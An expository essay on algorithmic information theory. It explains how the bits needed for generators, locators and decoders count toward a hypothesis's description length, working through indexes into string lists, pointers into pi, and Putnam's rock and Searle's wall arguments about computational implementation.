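# The bit cost of decoders and pointers in simplicity-weighted hypotheses

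## Description length as a weight on hypotheses

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*). Solomonoff wanted a general method of inductive inference, a way to weigh the many explanations that fit the same observations. His proposal formalizes Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that do equally well. A *simplicity prior* gives every hypothesis a weight before any evidence comes in, and the weight halves with each extra bit needed to state the hypothesis.

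The length of a hypothesis includes the instructions that pick out the right item from a program's output and turn it into a prediction. A very short program can list every possible string of 0s and 1s, or run a simple physical system through an enormous number of states, and the string to be explained will turn up somewhere in the output. Whether the whole hypothesis is short then depends on those instructions.

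### Programs as hypotheses

Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, defends the view that a theory is a computer program for calculating observations. Suppose the observations form a string of bits, such as a camera's data file or a person's answers to yes-or-no questions. A deterministic hypothesis about them is a program that prints the string. If the program keeps printing after the observed bits, the additional bits are its prediction. The *description length* of the hypothesis is the number of bits in the program.

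*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two numbers of a thousand digits each. One is a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print. The other has no pattern, so a program that prints it must contain all its digits. The phrase "a random thousand digit number" is also short, but it fits a vast number of numbers, so it does not completely describe any of them.

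Bit counts also depend on the programming language, so the theory fixes one universal computer, the *reference machine*, and measures all programs on it. Changing the machine shifts every length by at most a constant.

### Self-delimiting programs and the Kraft inequality

Programs in this theory must be *self-delimiting*, meaning that the machine can determine from the program alone where the program ends. Grünwald and Vitányi give an example of the ambiguity that arises otherwise. If a sender transmits 00 and then 00 again, the receiver sees 0000, which could equally be 0 followed by 000. To prevent this, the theory admits only a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another. A machine reading from left to right can then stop as soon as it has read a complete program, because no other program in the set starts with it. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part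 I* (2010), Leonid Levin and Péter Gács in 1974 and Chaitin in 1975 introduced the version of the theory with this requirement.

Making a string self-delimiting adds bits. One method writes a string of n bits as n ones, then a zero, then the string itself, so that 01101 becomes 11111001101. The number of leading ones is the number of bits to read after the zero. The total is 2n + 1 bits. A better method encodes the length of the string this way, then writes the string itself, and needs only about n + 2 log n + 1 bits, with the logarithm to base 2. For a string of 1,000 bits, the two methods take 2,001 and about 1,021 bits. The overhead is small but never zero, and it applies to any number that a hypothesis has to contain.

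The benefit is a proper set of weights. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a picture of them: each time the machine reads a new bit of its program, someone tosses a fair coin to supply it. A particular program of L bits then comes up with probability 2^(−L). Since no program is the beginning of another, a single run of tosses can start with at most one complete program. The probabilities therefore belong to mutually exclusive events, and over all programs p they satisfy

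Σ 2^(−L(p)) ≤ 1.

This is the *Kraft inequality*. For example, the four code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1, so adding a fifth word would make the code ambiguous. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, some self-delimiting code has exactly those lengths. If codes did not have to be self-delimiting, the weights could not serve as probabilities. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, each with weight 2^(−n), so the strings of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

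Putting an end marker after each program does not remove the need for self-delimiting programs. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) considers the two ways to build a machine that uses end markers. If the machine rejects everything that continues past the marker, the valid programs are self-delimiting, and the marker adds a few bits to each. If it accepts padded versions as further valid programs, the weights can sum to more than 1, and program length then no longer corresponds to a probability.

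Any prior over infinitely many programs must eventually favour short ones in a loose sense, since at most a thousand programs can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more. This does not determine how fast probability falls with length. The factor of one half per bit is a further assumption, which comes from treating each bit as a fair coin flip.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x. The *conditional* complexity K(x|s) is the length of the shortest such program when the machine also receives another string s as input. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a long, complex sequence repeated many times. Its complexity is high because a program for it must contain the sequence once, but given one copy of the sequence, a short copying routine is enough. When a hypothesis is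 called simple "given" s, the bits of s are not counted, and they may contain all the content.

No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. Writing a program that prints x and counting its bits gives an upper bound, but a shorter program might usually still exist. Comparing the lengths of two programs that people have written therefore compares upper bounds, and a shorter encoding of either program could reverse the result.

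Many different programs print the same string x, but the coding theorem, a standard result, shows that their total weight equals that of the shortest one, 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. Ruffini also shows that, once x is known, the programs at least k bits longer than the shortest have a combined posterior probability of at most a constant times 2^(−k). For individual strings, it is therefore reasonable to consider only the shortest program. This is less safe for hypotheses that are themselves probability distributions. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* weights such a hypothesis by the chance that random code produces it, and argues that this weight differs meaningfully from one based on the shortest encoding.

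### Bits as odds

If two hypotheses A and B both reproduce the data so far and have lengths of L(A) and L(B) bits, the odds in favour of A are 2^(L(B) − L(A)) to 1. If A takes 500 bits and B takes 520, the odds are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. A difference of 10 bits gives odds of about a thousand to one, and a difference of 3 bits gives odds of only eight to one.

The relative weight of two programs depends only on the difference in their lengths. A program of 5,000,000 bits gets about a million times the weight of one of 5,000,020 bits, although the second is only 0.0004 per cent longer. People tend to treat two such programs as equally complex, which is a serious mistake under this prior.

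Evidence can overturn these odds where the hypotheses disagree. A deterministic program that prints one wrong bit gets zero weight. A probabilistic hypothesis loses weight gradually. If A gives each new bit probability one half and B predicts every bit correctly with certainty, 20 new bits bring the million-to-one odds back to even. Solomonoff proved that description length also bounds the total error of a predictor that mixes all hypotheses by these weights.

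### Generator, locator and decoder

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, applies this bookkeeping to physical theories that claim to cover the whole universe. He points out that a program simulating a universe does not by itself account for anything an observer in it has seen. He requires a complete theory to specify the initial conditions, the law by which the state evolves, any random noise, and the observer's location and powers of perception.

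His formal version has two programs. A program q produces the universe as one very long string. A program s reads that string and extracts from it the sequence of observations. The pair is admissible only if the extracted sequence agrees with the observer's actual record in every bit, and among admissible pairs Hutter selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s). His s covers both where the observer is and how the observer perceives. These two jobs can differ enormously in cost, so it helps to separate them:

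L(hypothesis) = L(generator) + L(locator) + L(decoder) + c.

The *generator*, such as a physics or an enumeration, produces a large body of states or strings. The *locator*, also called a pointer or address, specifies where in that output to look. It may be a set of coordinates, a search rule, or an *index*, which is a number that picks one item from a list. The *decoder* turns the located states into output symbols. The constant c accounts for a small fixed program that reads the parts, runs them in order and prints the result. Ruffini uses such a "wrapper" to join two programs, and its size does not depend on what the programs contain. The parts are self-delimiting, so they can follow one another without separators.

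If each part is described separately, the sum of their lengths is an upper bound, because parts that share information can have a shorter joint description. For example, a locator may use a sorted list that the generator has already built. The locator's length should therefore be measured given the generator, and the decoder's length given both the generator and the locator.

Bits can also move from one part of a hypothesis to another, as Hutter's comparison of the geocentric and heliocentric models shows. The geocentric model puts a stationary Earth at the centre, so it gives the planets' positions in the sky more or less directly and needs little decoding. The heliocentric model has a simpler generator, but its output needs a change of coordinates to match what an astronomer on Earth records. If both models fitted the data perfectly, the heliocentric one would have the shorter total description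 only if its generator saved more bits than the conversion added.

The same holds more strongly for a program that runs a universe but has no instruction about what to print. Ruffini's machine has a work tape and a separate output tape, and only the output tape counts, so a program that computes the whole history of the universe on its work tape and prints nothing makes no prediction. Printing everything does not help, because the output would begin with the first state of the universe, while the data begin with, say, a person's first answer. The program would almost certainly fail to match the data within the first few bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* illustrates the point with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure. A very simple equation describes the whole figure, but a description of one particular swirl must also specify where it is.

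### Two cheap-looking hypotheses and the intended agent model

Suppose a person has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone wants an *intended agent model* of this person, which is an explicit description that gives the answer the person would give to any question, including questions nobody has asked. The *literal record*, at the other extreme, is a program that only lists the 1,000 answers. It takes about 1,021 bits with the better of the two codes above, plus a short print instruction, and it contains no information about how the person would answer question 1,001.

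Two further hypotheses appear to be shorter than both of these. The first lists all strings and selects string number i. Hutter discusses a universe of this type, "All-a-Carte", which consists of the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in a single row. Every finite string appears somewhere in that row, including the person's answers. A few lines of code generate the row, so the hypothesis seems tiny if one counts only the code and leaves out the bits needed to specify i.

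The other uses a rock on a windowsill, whose molecules pass through a long series of different physical states. The decoder pairs the state at the first moment with the person's first answer, the state at the second moment with the second answer, and so on. Under this pairing the rock produces all 1,000 answers, and the physics of a rock is fairly simple. But all the information about the person is in the pairing, which is part of the decoder.

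| Hypothesis | Generator | Locator | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings plus an index | a program that counts | the number i | almost nothing |
| A rock plus a decoder | the physics of the rock | a starting time | the pairing of states with answers |
| A physical world plus an address | the laws and initial state of the world | where and when the person answers | a rule for reading the answers off matter |
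| Intended agent model | a description of the person | almost nothing | almost nothing |

The third row of the table is the serious rival to the intended agent model. A natural way to define a person formally is to record some behaviour and then choose the shortest program that reproduces the record. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warns that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may be essentially that description. Describing a person explicitly takes a great many bits, while the laws of physics, which produce that person, might take few.

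The two programs would agree on all 1,000 recorded answers, but they can differ on a hypothetical question, the kind the definition was meant to handle. The intended agent model takes the question as input and works out the person's reply. Nobody in the physical world ever asked the person that question, so the program with the address outputs whatever its locator and decoder find next, such as the answer to some other question or the state of the desk after the person has left the room. The program isn't penalised for this, because the record ends before the two outputs differ.

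The size of the gap also matters. If the physical hypothesis is one bit shorter, a definition that selects the shortest program excludes the intended model entirely, while a prior over the same two hypotheses would give the intended model a third of the weight.

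## The cost of an index into a list of all strings

The hypothesis "list all strings and take number i" needs only slightly more bits than i itself. The number of bits i needs depends on the list, and it can be calculated exactly for the most natural list.

### The index of a string is the string

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, orders binary strings by length, then by numerical value, and numbers them from 1, starting with the empty string.

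| Position | Position in binary | String |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (empty) |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 00 |
| 5 | 101 | 01 |
| 6 | 110 | 10 |
| 7 | 111 | 11 |
| 8 | 1000 | 000 |
| 22 | 10110 | 0110 |

In binary, the position of a string x is the digit 1 followed by x. There are 2^n − 1 strings shorter than n bits, so the n-bit strings begin at position 2^n. The n-bit string that represents the number v in binary is therefore at position 2^n + v, and adding 2^n to v puts a 1 in front of the string's n bits. For example, 0110 has four bits and represents 6, so its position is 16 + 6 = 22, which is 10110 in binary. *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* starts the same list at 0, so its string number i is the binary form of i + 1 without the leading 1.

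The position of the person's 1,000 answers is thus a 1,001-bit number, made up of a 1 followed by the answers. The enumerator runs through at least 2^1000 − 1 other strings before it prints the answers, and the simplicity prior does not penalize this running time. Deleting the first digit of the index gives the same output.

The index also has to be self-delimiting. A program can omit the leading 1, which is the same for every string, but must then encode how many bits follow. For the 1,000 answers, the index takes about 1,021 bits, the same as the literal record. The overhead is proportionally larger for short strings. In an example from *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*, the same method encodes 01011 as 1101001011, where the first five bits give only the length.

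A better code for the length saves a little. Bédard proves that every n-bit string x satisfies

K(x) ≤ n + K(n) + c.

The program that achieves this bound contains a shortest program for n, followed by x written out in full. Applying the bound again to n, and then to the length of n, gives log i + log log i + log log log i plus smaller terms, where i is the position of x. For the 1,000 answers, the first three terms add up to about 1,013 bits. In general, the program can't be shortened much further, because infinitely many positions have a complexity above the sum of those three terms.

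The hypothesis "all strings plus an index" is therefore the literal record plus an unnecessary enumerator, which makes it slightly longer than the record without predicting anything more.

Other lists give the same result up to a constant. Suppose a program lists every string exactly once, in any order, and x is item i. A short routine can turn a program for i into a program for x by running the listing program as far as item i and printing that item, and another can turn a program for x into a program for i by running the listing program until x appears and printing its position. K(i) and K(x) therefore differ by at most a constant, which depends on the listing program but not on x.

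The first of these routines works even if the list contains repetitions or omits some strings. Whatever the generator, a generator and an index that together print x form a program for x, so

L(generator) + L(index) + c ≥ K(x).

### Most strings have no short description

A short index thus requires a small K(x), which few strings have. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1 bit strings shorter than n − k bits, and each of them, run as a program, prints at most one string. At least 2^n − 2^(n−k) + 1 of the n-bit strings therefore have no program shorter than n − k bits. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* states that at least half of all n-bit strings cannot be shortened by more than one bit, and at least three quarters cannot be shortened by more than two. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

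Bédard points out that this count overestimates how many strings of the given length short programs can print. Some of the programs never halt, some print strings of another length, and some print the same string as another program. The count also treats every bit string as a possible program, so it overestimates even more if programs must be self-delimiting, because there are fewer of those.

The argument still holds if we give the machine other information without counting its bits, such as the complete list of strings, the digits of pi, or a simulation of a universe. The remaining instructions must still distinguish x from the other n-bit strings, and there are fewer than 2^(n−k) instructions shorter than n − k bits. For most strings, the locator and decoder therefore still total nearly n bits.

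This is true of most strings, but it doesn't identify which ones. Chaitin proved that any fixed system of axioms has a threshold above which it cannot prove that a particular string is that complex. Bédard supposes, for illustration, that the standard axioms of set theory have a complexity of 5,000 bits. The overwhelming majority of 6,000-bit strings then have a complexity above 5,000, but those axioms cannot prove this for any particular string. It may therefore be impossible to prove that a particular long record of answers has no short index. A person's answers are also not a typical bit string, because people are consistent and some questions resemble others.

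### Searching the digits of pi

According to a popular claim, the digits of pi contain everyone's life story in code. A short program computes pi, but describing a string as "the digits of pi from position i onwards" also requires specifying i, which can take more digits than the string itself. Scientific American's *Big Numbers Are Big* gives some small examples, using two digits for each letter. SOS becomes 181418, which appears at digit 1,377,767, so the pointer has seven digits and the string has six. EVELYN becomes 042104112413, which does not occur in the first 2 billion digits. A given block of twelve digits has only about a one in 500 chance of appearing in 2 billion random digits.

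*A simple proof of the formula of Solov'ev–Nielsen–Blom* (Yoshida, 2024) gives a short proof of an exact formula for the expected wait for a string in a sequence of random bits. For a string of n fair bits, the expected wait is 2^n plus the expected wait for the longest shorter string that both begins and ends it. For 0110 that shorter string is 0, which takes 2 bits on average to appear, so the expected wait is 16 + 2 = 18 bits. For 0001 no such string exists, and the expected wait is 16 bits. For 0000 it is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30 bits, because occurrences of 0000 overlap and come in clusters with long gaps between them. Averaged over all n-bit strings, the expected wait is 2^n + n − 1 bits, measured to the last bit of the string. The average starting position is therefore 2^n, which takes n + 1 bits to write, and the pointer must also encode where to stop reading.

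A particular string may turn up early, but at most 2^(n−k) different n-bit strings can start in the first 2^(n−k) places of a sequence, a fraction 2^(−k) of all n-bit strings. So at most about one string in a million can start early enough to save 20 bits. This bound applies to every sequence, random or not.

A pointer to patterned data can be shorter if the sequence being searched has the same patterns. *Recurrence times, waiting times and universal entropy production estimators* (2022) discusses a theorem about how long the first n symbols of a sequence take to recur. For a large class of random sources, the logarithm of that time divided by n approaches the entropy rate, which is the average information per symbol. A fair coin has a rate of one bit per toss. If the person's answers came from a source with a rate of half a bit per answer, a pointer into more output from the same source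 would need about 500 bits for 1,000 answers. An ordinary compression code designed for that source would also need about 500 bits, so the search has no advantage.

For pi, the waiting times are only estimates. A number is *normal* in base 10 if every block of k digits occurs with a limiting frequency of 10^(−k). Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, note that nobody has proved this for pi, so some strings might never occur in it, in which case no pointer to them exists. The numerical evidence favours normality. A computation at the end of 2025 reached 314 trillion decimal digits, which Razeto and Rossi used to generate random points in a square. The share of points inside a quarter circle gave an estimate for pi of 3.14159313 ± 0.00000035, about 1.4 standard errors from the true value. They do not regard this as a proof. The computed digits are also far fewer than the hypothesis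 requires. Its 1,000 yes-or-no answers correspond to about 301 decimal digits, and a given block of that length would first occur around position 10^301.

### Changing the order of the list

An enumerator can also list the person's answers first, so that the index is 1, but it then has to contain the answers. For example, a program can put 0110 first by taking the usual list and swapping items 1 and 22, but the swap instruction includes the number 22, which is the index of 0110 in the usual list. By the inequality above, if the index is shorter than K(x) bits, the generator has to contain at least the missing bits, up to the constant c.

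An order that favours a whole class of strings is more useful. Suppose the person answered yes exactly 900 times out of 1,000. About 2^464 strings fit that description, and a short program can list only those. An index into this list takes about 465 bits instead of 1,001, and the program needs perhaps 20 or 30 more to encode the two numbers. The saving of about 500 bits comes from a regularity in the answers, which the program now encodes. A probabilistic hypothesis that gives each yes a probability of 0.9 saves nearly as much and also predicts the next answer.

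A machine could also list the outputs of all programs. Many programs never stop, so the machine can't wait for each one to finish before starting the next. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) describes the standard solution, *dovetailing*. The first program runs on every second step, the second on every second remaining step, and so on. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so every computable string appears. The code for this is short.

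The index now specifies a program. In the length-ordered numbering, the position of a program p is the digit 1 followed by p, so naming p by its number takes as many bits as writing p. The shortest way to specify x is through its shortest program, which takes about K(x) bits. That can be far less than n for a patterned string, so this list is better than the list of all strings. But "run every program and take the output of p" is never shorter than p by more than a constant, and running p alone gives the same output. Numbering the programs by the order in which they halt doesn't avoid this limit, because the inequality holds for any numbering.

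### Adding up every occurrence

So far each string has had one index, but a string may occur in many places. In an endless random sequence, an n-bit string occurs about once in every 2^n places, and each occurrence gives another hypothesis that prints the string. The combined weight of these hypotheses may be large even though each weight is tiny.

Counting all occurrences of a string instead of only the first reduces its effective code length by only a few bits. In a code that uses log i + 2 log log i + 1 bits for position i, later positions have longer codes and therefore smaller weights. Including them multiplies the total weight of an n-bit string by roughly 0.7n. For a string of 1,000 bits, that is a factor of about 700, equivalent to between 9 and 10 bits out of more than 1,000.

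The coding theorem settles the matter for all possible routes to x together. Let P(x) be the total weight of every program that prints x:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p)), summed over all programs p that print x.

The theorem gives a constant C, which depends on the reference machine but not on x, such that

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ C · 2^(−K(x)).

The left-hand inequality is immediate, because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The right-hand one says that a string cannot get a large weight from many long programs unless it also has a short one. Bédard proves it by constructing the short program:

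1. A fixed machine T runs all programs by dovetailing. For each string, it keeps a running total of the weights of the programs that have halted and printed that string.
2. Whenever the leading 1 in the binary expansion of the total for x moves to a higher place, T reserves a new address for x. A running total of S gets an address of about −log S + 1 bits, so the addresses for x get shorter as the total grows.
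3. All the addresses reserved for x have a combined weight of at most P(x). The sum of P(x) over all strings is at most 1, so by the Kraft inequality T never runs out of addresses.
4. The last address reserved for x has about −log P(x) + 1 bits. When T receives this address as input, it repeats the whole process until it reserves the address, and then prints the string.

The reference machine can simulate T using a fixed number of extra bits, so K(x) is at most −log P(x) plus a constant. For example, if 1,024 different programs of 1,000 bits each print x, their total weight is 2^(−990), and x has a single program of about 990 bits plus the bits needed to simulate T. If only a few programs print x, the bits needed to simulate T may outnumber the bits saved.

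### When an index is cheap

A large number can have a short description. If the person answered no to all 1,000 questions, and 0 stands for no, the record is a string of 1,000 zeros. Its position in the length-ordered list is 2^1000. That number has 302 decimal digits, but a program can compute it from the number 1,000. Bédard gives a more extreme case, a tower of k twos in which each 2 is the exponent of the one below. Its complexity is at most about log k plus a constant, but even for moderate k no one could write the number out.

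Patterns of this kind need not be visible. Schmidhuber observes in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that the second billion bits of pi look highly random, but a very short algorithm computes them. A pointer to them also takes few bits, because "start after the first billion" is a simple instruction. If someone's data were those bits, "pi plus a position" would be an excellent hypothesis.

An index therefore takes few bits to describe exactly when the string is simple. Even then, the enumerator for the length-ordered list contributes nothing, because the short description of 2^1000 already contains the pattern of the thousand zeros, and a program that prints the zeros directly is about as short.

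### Ensembles of all programs and all strings

Some theories of physics propose that every possible universe exists, partly on the grounds that the whole collection is simpler than any one member. Schmidhuber argues that a program that runs all computable universes takes far fewer bits than a program for one arbitrarily chosen universe because, by the counting argument, almost all individual histories are incompressible. For example, a program for one particular history with random noise must contain the outcome of every random event, which a program that runs all the histories leaves out.

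The comparison concerns the length of the generator, and Schmidhuber distinguishes a set from its members. A short program can compute every finite beginning of every real number, although most real numbers have no finite description. He needs a probability for each universe to ask which one an observer is in. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being in universe x, given that the observer exists, is proportional to the prior probability of x. In his 1997 paper, that prior is the total weight of the programs that compute the history of x. By the coding theorem, the shortest program dominates this sum. So if a universe contains a million bits of incompressible noise, those bits lengthen its shortest program and lower its prior, even though the program for the whole ensemble omits them. Hutter counts bits the same way when he ranks multiverse theories.

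We cannot avoid the bit cost of specifying each universe by giving all universes equal weight. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that all self-consistent mathematical structures exist, with equal statistical weight. Schmidhuber replies that there are infinitely many such structures, so they cannot all have the same positive probability.

Standish (2018), in *Why Occam's Razor*, avoids this obstacle by using a uniform measure on the set of all infinite binary strings. A set of strings can then have positive probability even though each single string has probability zero. Standish assigns the whole set an information content of zero because describing it fixes no bits. No machine has to generate the set, and dovetailing could list only finite prefixes of its strings, because the infinite strings are uncountable.

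In Standish's theory, the number of bits needed to specify a world depends on the observer, who reads a string from the beginning and attaches a meaning to it after finitely many bits. If only the first n bits matter, all the strings that share them look the same to the observer and make up a fraction 2^(−n) of the set. Adding up these fractions for all the beginnings with the same meaning gives the formula for P(x) again, with the observer in place of the reference machine. Worlds that take few bits to specify therefore fill most of the set. Standish's example of a world that takes many bits to specify is one where air molecules come together to form a fire-breathing dragon. The set includes such a world, but picking it out means specifying the states of some 10^30 molecules, so its share is vanishingly small compared with that of a world with a simple initial state and simple laws.

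## The cost of reading outputs off a rock

For the rock on the windowsill, the extra bits are needed in the decoder instead of the index. The motion of the rock's molecules doesn't depend on the person's answers, so the pairing has to supply any connection between them. Philosophers of mind have argued about such pairings for decades, because many of them hold that anything running the right program has a mind. On that view, a rock that runs every program would have every kind of mind.

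### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam helped to found the computational theory of mind but turned against it in *Representation and Reality* (1988). An appendix to the book offers a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to its surroundings, realizes every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and a table of which state follows which. As quoted in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), the theorem covers automata without input or output and holds for any number of steps and any stretch of time. John Searle argued for a similar claim in less detail, using the example of a wall that runs the word processor Wordstar under the right interpretation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) traces the argument further back, to Ian Hinckfuss.

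Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs Putnam's proof with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. He divides the time into seven one-minute stages, s1 to s7. The automaton alternates between two states, A and B, so its sequence is ABABABA. Putnam defines a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock then goes through abababa, which matches the automaton step by step. The same method works for any sequence.

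### Counting the bits of the pairing

Suppose the person's first seven answers were 0110100, with 1 for yes. To read them off the rock, the decoder groups s2, s3 and s5 under 1 and the other four stages under 0. There are 2^7 = 128 ways to sort seven stages into two labelled groups, one way for each seven-bit string. Specifying the right grouping therefore takes seven bits, the same number as writing down the answers.

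The decoder must also recognize the stages. A full physical description of even one of them would have to cover every molecule in the rock, which takes far more bits than the answers do. It is cheaper to find a part of the rock that works as a clock, such as a patch of slowly decaying radioactive material. The decoder reads the minute from the clock and looks it up in a table:

| Clock reading | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
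|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The clock readings are in order, so the program needs to store only the bottom row of the table, which is the string of answers. For 1,000 answers, the table takes about 1,021 bits in self-delimiting form, the same as the literal record. The hypothesis must also include the physics of the rock, the starting time and a routine for reading the clock. Deleting these and printing the table directly gives the same output with a shorter program.

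If the answers have a pattern, the decoder can store them in compressed form, but so can a program without a rock. The rock is useful only if its states make the answers easier to describe.

### How much a physical state can save

Let s be the state of the rock, written out as a string, and let d be a decoder that turns s into the answers x. Then d, together with a small fixed routine that runs it on s, is a program that prints x when s is supplied free. K(x|s) is the length of the shortest such program, so

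L(d) ≥ K(x|s) − c,

where c depends only on the reference machine. This holds for every decoder, including lookup tables and neural networks. If s is the rock's whole history, the instructions for choosing a moment count as part of d, and the bound covers the locator as well.

Using s can save up to K(x) − K(x|s) bits, which measures how much information s contains about x. If the person carved the answers into the rock, the saving can be large, because a short rule for reading the marks replaces a table of answers. If the rock has nothing to do with the person, a large saving would be a coincidence, and we can calculate how unlikely it is.

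Suppose a random process produces the state, a program can simulate the process, and the process does not depend on x. Let f be the probability that the state allows a decoder at least k bits shorter than K(x). Now consider a machine that works entirely from coin tosses:

1. It uses some tosses to simulate the random process and produce a state s.
2. It reads further tosses as a self-delimiting decoder d.
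3. It runs d on s and prints the result.

With probability f, the machine produces a state for which some decoder of at most K(x) − k bits prints x. The coins then spell out that decoder with probability at least 2^(−(K(x) − k)). So the machine prints x with probability at least f · 2^(k − K(x)). By the coding theorem, however, no machine that runs on coin tosses can print x with probability above C · 2^(−K(x)), where C depends on the machine but not on x. Therefore

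f ≤ C · 2^(−k).

Apart from the constant C, a saving of 20 bits occurs for at most about one state in a million. C can be large if the description of the random process is long, because that description might contain part of x. But those bits already count toward the length of the hypothesis, as part of its generator.

The bound does not depend on the size of the rock. A larger rock contains more patterns, and some of them may match part of the record, but the decoder then needs more bits to specify which pattern to use. Searching through the rock's states over time doesn't help either. Among a million unrelated states there may well be one that saves 20 bits, but specifying which one takes about 20 bits.

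### Questions that nobody asked

Chalmers objects to Putnam's proof on different grounds, arguing that a system implements an automaton only if it would also behave correctly in circumstances that did not arise. However it came to be in a state corresponding to A, it would have to move next to one corresponding to B. Putnam's rock fails this test because slightly different weather could have put it in a state the mapping doesn't cover. The mapping reproduces only a *trace*, the record of a single run, so it also omits every state of the automaton that didn't come up during those seven minutes.

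For automata without input, this requirement is easy to meet. Chalmers shows that a system implements every such automaton if it has a reliable clock and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whichever of its many states someone sets it to. The clock provides the reliable sequence, and the other dial settings provide sequences for the states that the actual run missed. He concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. A person would have responded differently if the world had gone differently, whereas a videotape of that person's life contains only one sequence.

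Inputs change the bit count. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses multiplication as an example. For a system to multiply, the same mapping from its states to numbers has to give the right product for different inputs and on repeated runs. It isn't enough for the system to go once through states that we can label 3 × 3 = 9.

If each question is b bits long and each answer is yes or no, a complete table has 2^b entries. That is 1,024 entries for 10-bit questions and about a billion for 30-bit questions. For 300-bit questions, which are shorter than 40 characters of ordinary text, the table would need about 2 × 10^90 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A decoder that could physically exist must therefore compute the answers to questions of this length instead of listing them.

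The bound on decoders applies again, with the person's question-and-answer function F in place of the record x. A decoder that answers every question correctly is at least K(F|s) bits long, up to a constant. If the rock is unrelated to the person, this bound is almost certainly close to K(F), the length of the shortest program that answers as the person would. The decoder then contains an agent model, and the rock is unnecessary.

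The simplicity prior does not by itself impose Chalmers's requirement about other inputs, since it permits the literal record, which contains no answer to question 1,001. The two objections to the rock are therefore independent. The bit count shows that the rock does not help reproduce the record, and Chalmers's requirement shows that reproducing the record is not enough to model the person.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also uses conditional complexity against Putnam. Its framework credits a system only with outputs that are independent of one another. It argues that a wall produces almost no such outputs, because its state at one moment largely determines its state at the next, and relabelling the states does not change this. That argument is incomplete if the relabelling can be an arbitrary table. The table above can make the decoded outputs as independent as the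 person's answers were, and one has to count the table's bits to see that the independence comes from the table.

### Mappings that pass the test but contain the automaton

Requiring correct behaviour for all inputs still allows some strange implementations. Chalmers proves that if a system gives the right output for every input, adding a dial and a memory that records all inputs so far makes it implement every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. For example, one machine might output zero whatever it receives, while another tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero anyway. With a dial and an input memory, the first machine counts as implementing the second. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive.

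The length of the mapping explains the problem. The mapping has to match the memory state "inputs 4, 9 and 7 so far" to the state the prime-testing automaton would be in after those inputs. The proof finds this state by running the automaton on the list. A short description of the mapping therefore contains the automaton, and the added memory supplies only the inputs.

Chalmers's own solution describes minds with *combinatorial state automata*, whose states have many separate parts. Each part must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the regions must interact as the automaton's rules prescribe. A rock's states do not split up in this way. A false implementation is still possible in principle, but every region has to record the previous state of every other region. With three parts, the system triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times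 larger. Chalmers still thinks a better definition should exclude such systems. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open how to make that precise. Limiting the length of the mapping would be one way, since here too the mapping has to compute the automaton's states from the recorded history.

Mark Bishop denies that unexercised possibilities matter. His *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) gives up Putnam's full theorem and defends the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it runs a program. If experience depends only on what happens during the run, a trace is enough to cause trouble for the computational theory of mind. Chalmers acknowledges that the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a related difficulty in 1989. Blocking a connection in a part of the system that is inactive at the time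 changes what the system would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it changes what the system experiences.

The bit count does not depend on who is right about experience. A trace is a finite string, so a decoder that reads the trace t off a rock in state s needs at least K(t|s) bits, up to a constant. This bound is compatible with Bishop's claim that the mapping exists. It implies only that a simplicity prior gives the mapping very little weight when the trace is complex.

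### A waterfall that plays chess

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers how much computation a translation has to do. His example is a waterfall. The laws of physics take each of n possible initial states to a different final state. If we number the initial states 1 to n, we can number the final states in any order we like, so the waterfall can appear to carry out any reordering of those numbers. Depending on the labels, it might appear to play chess or factor integers.

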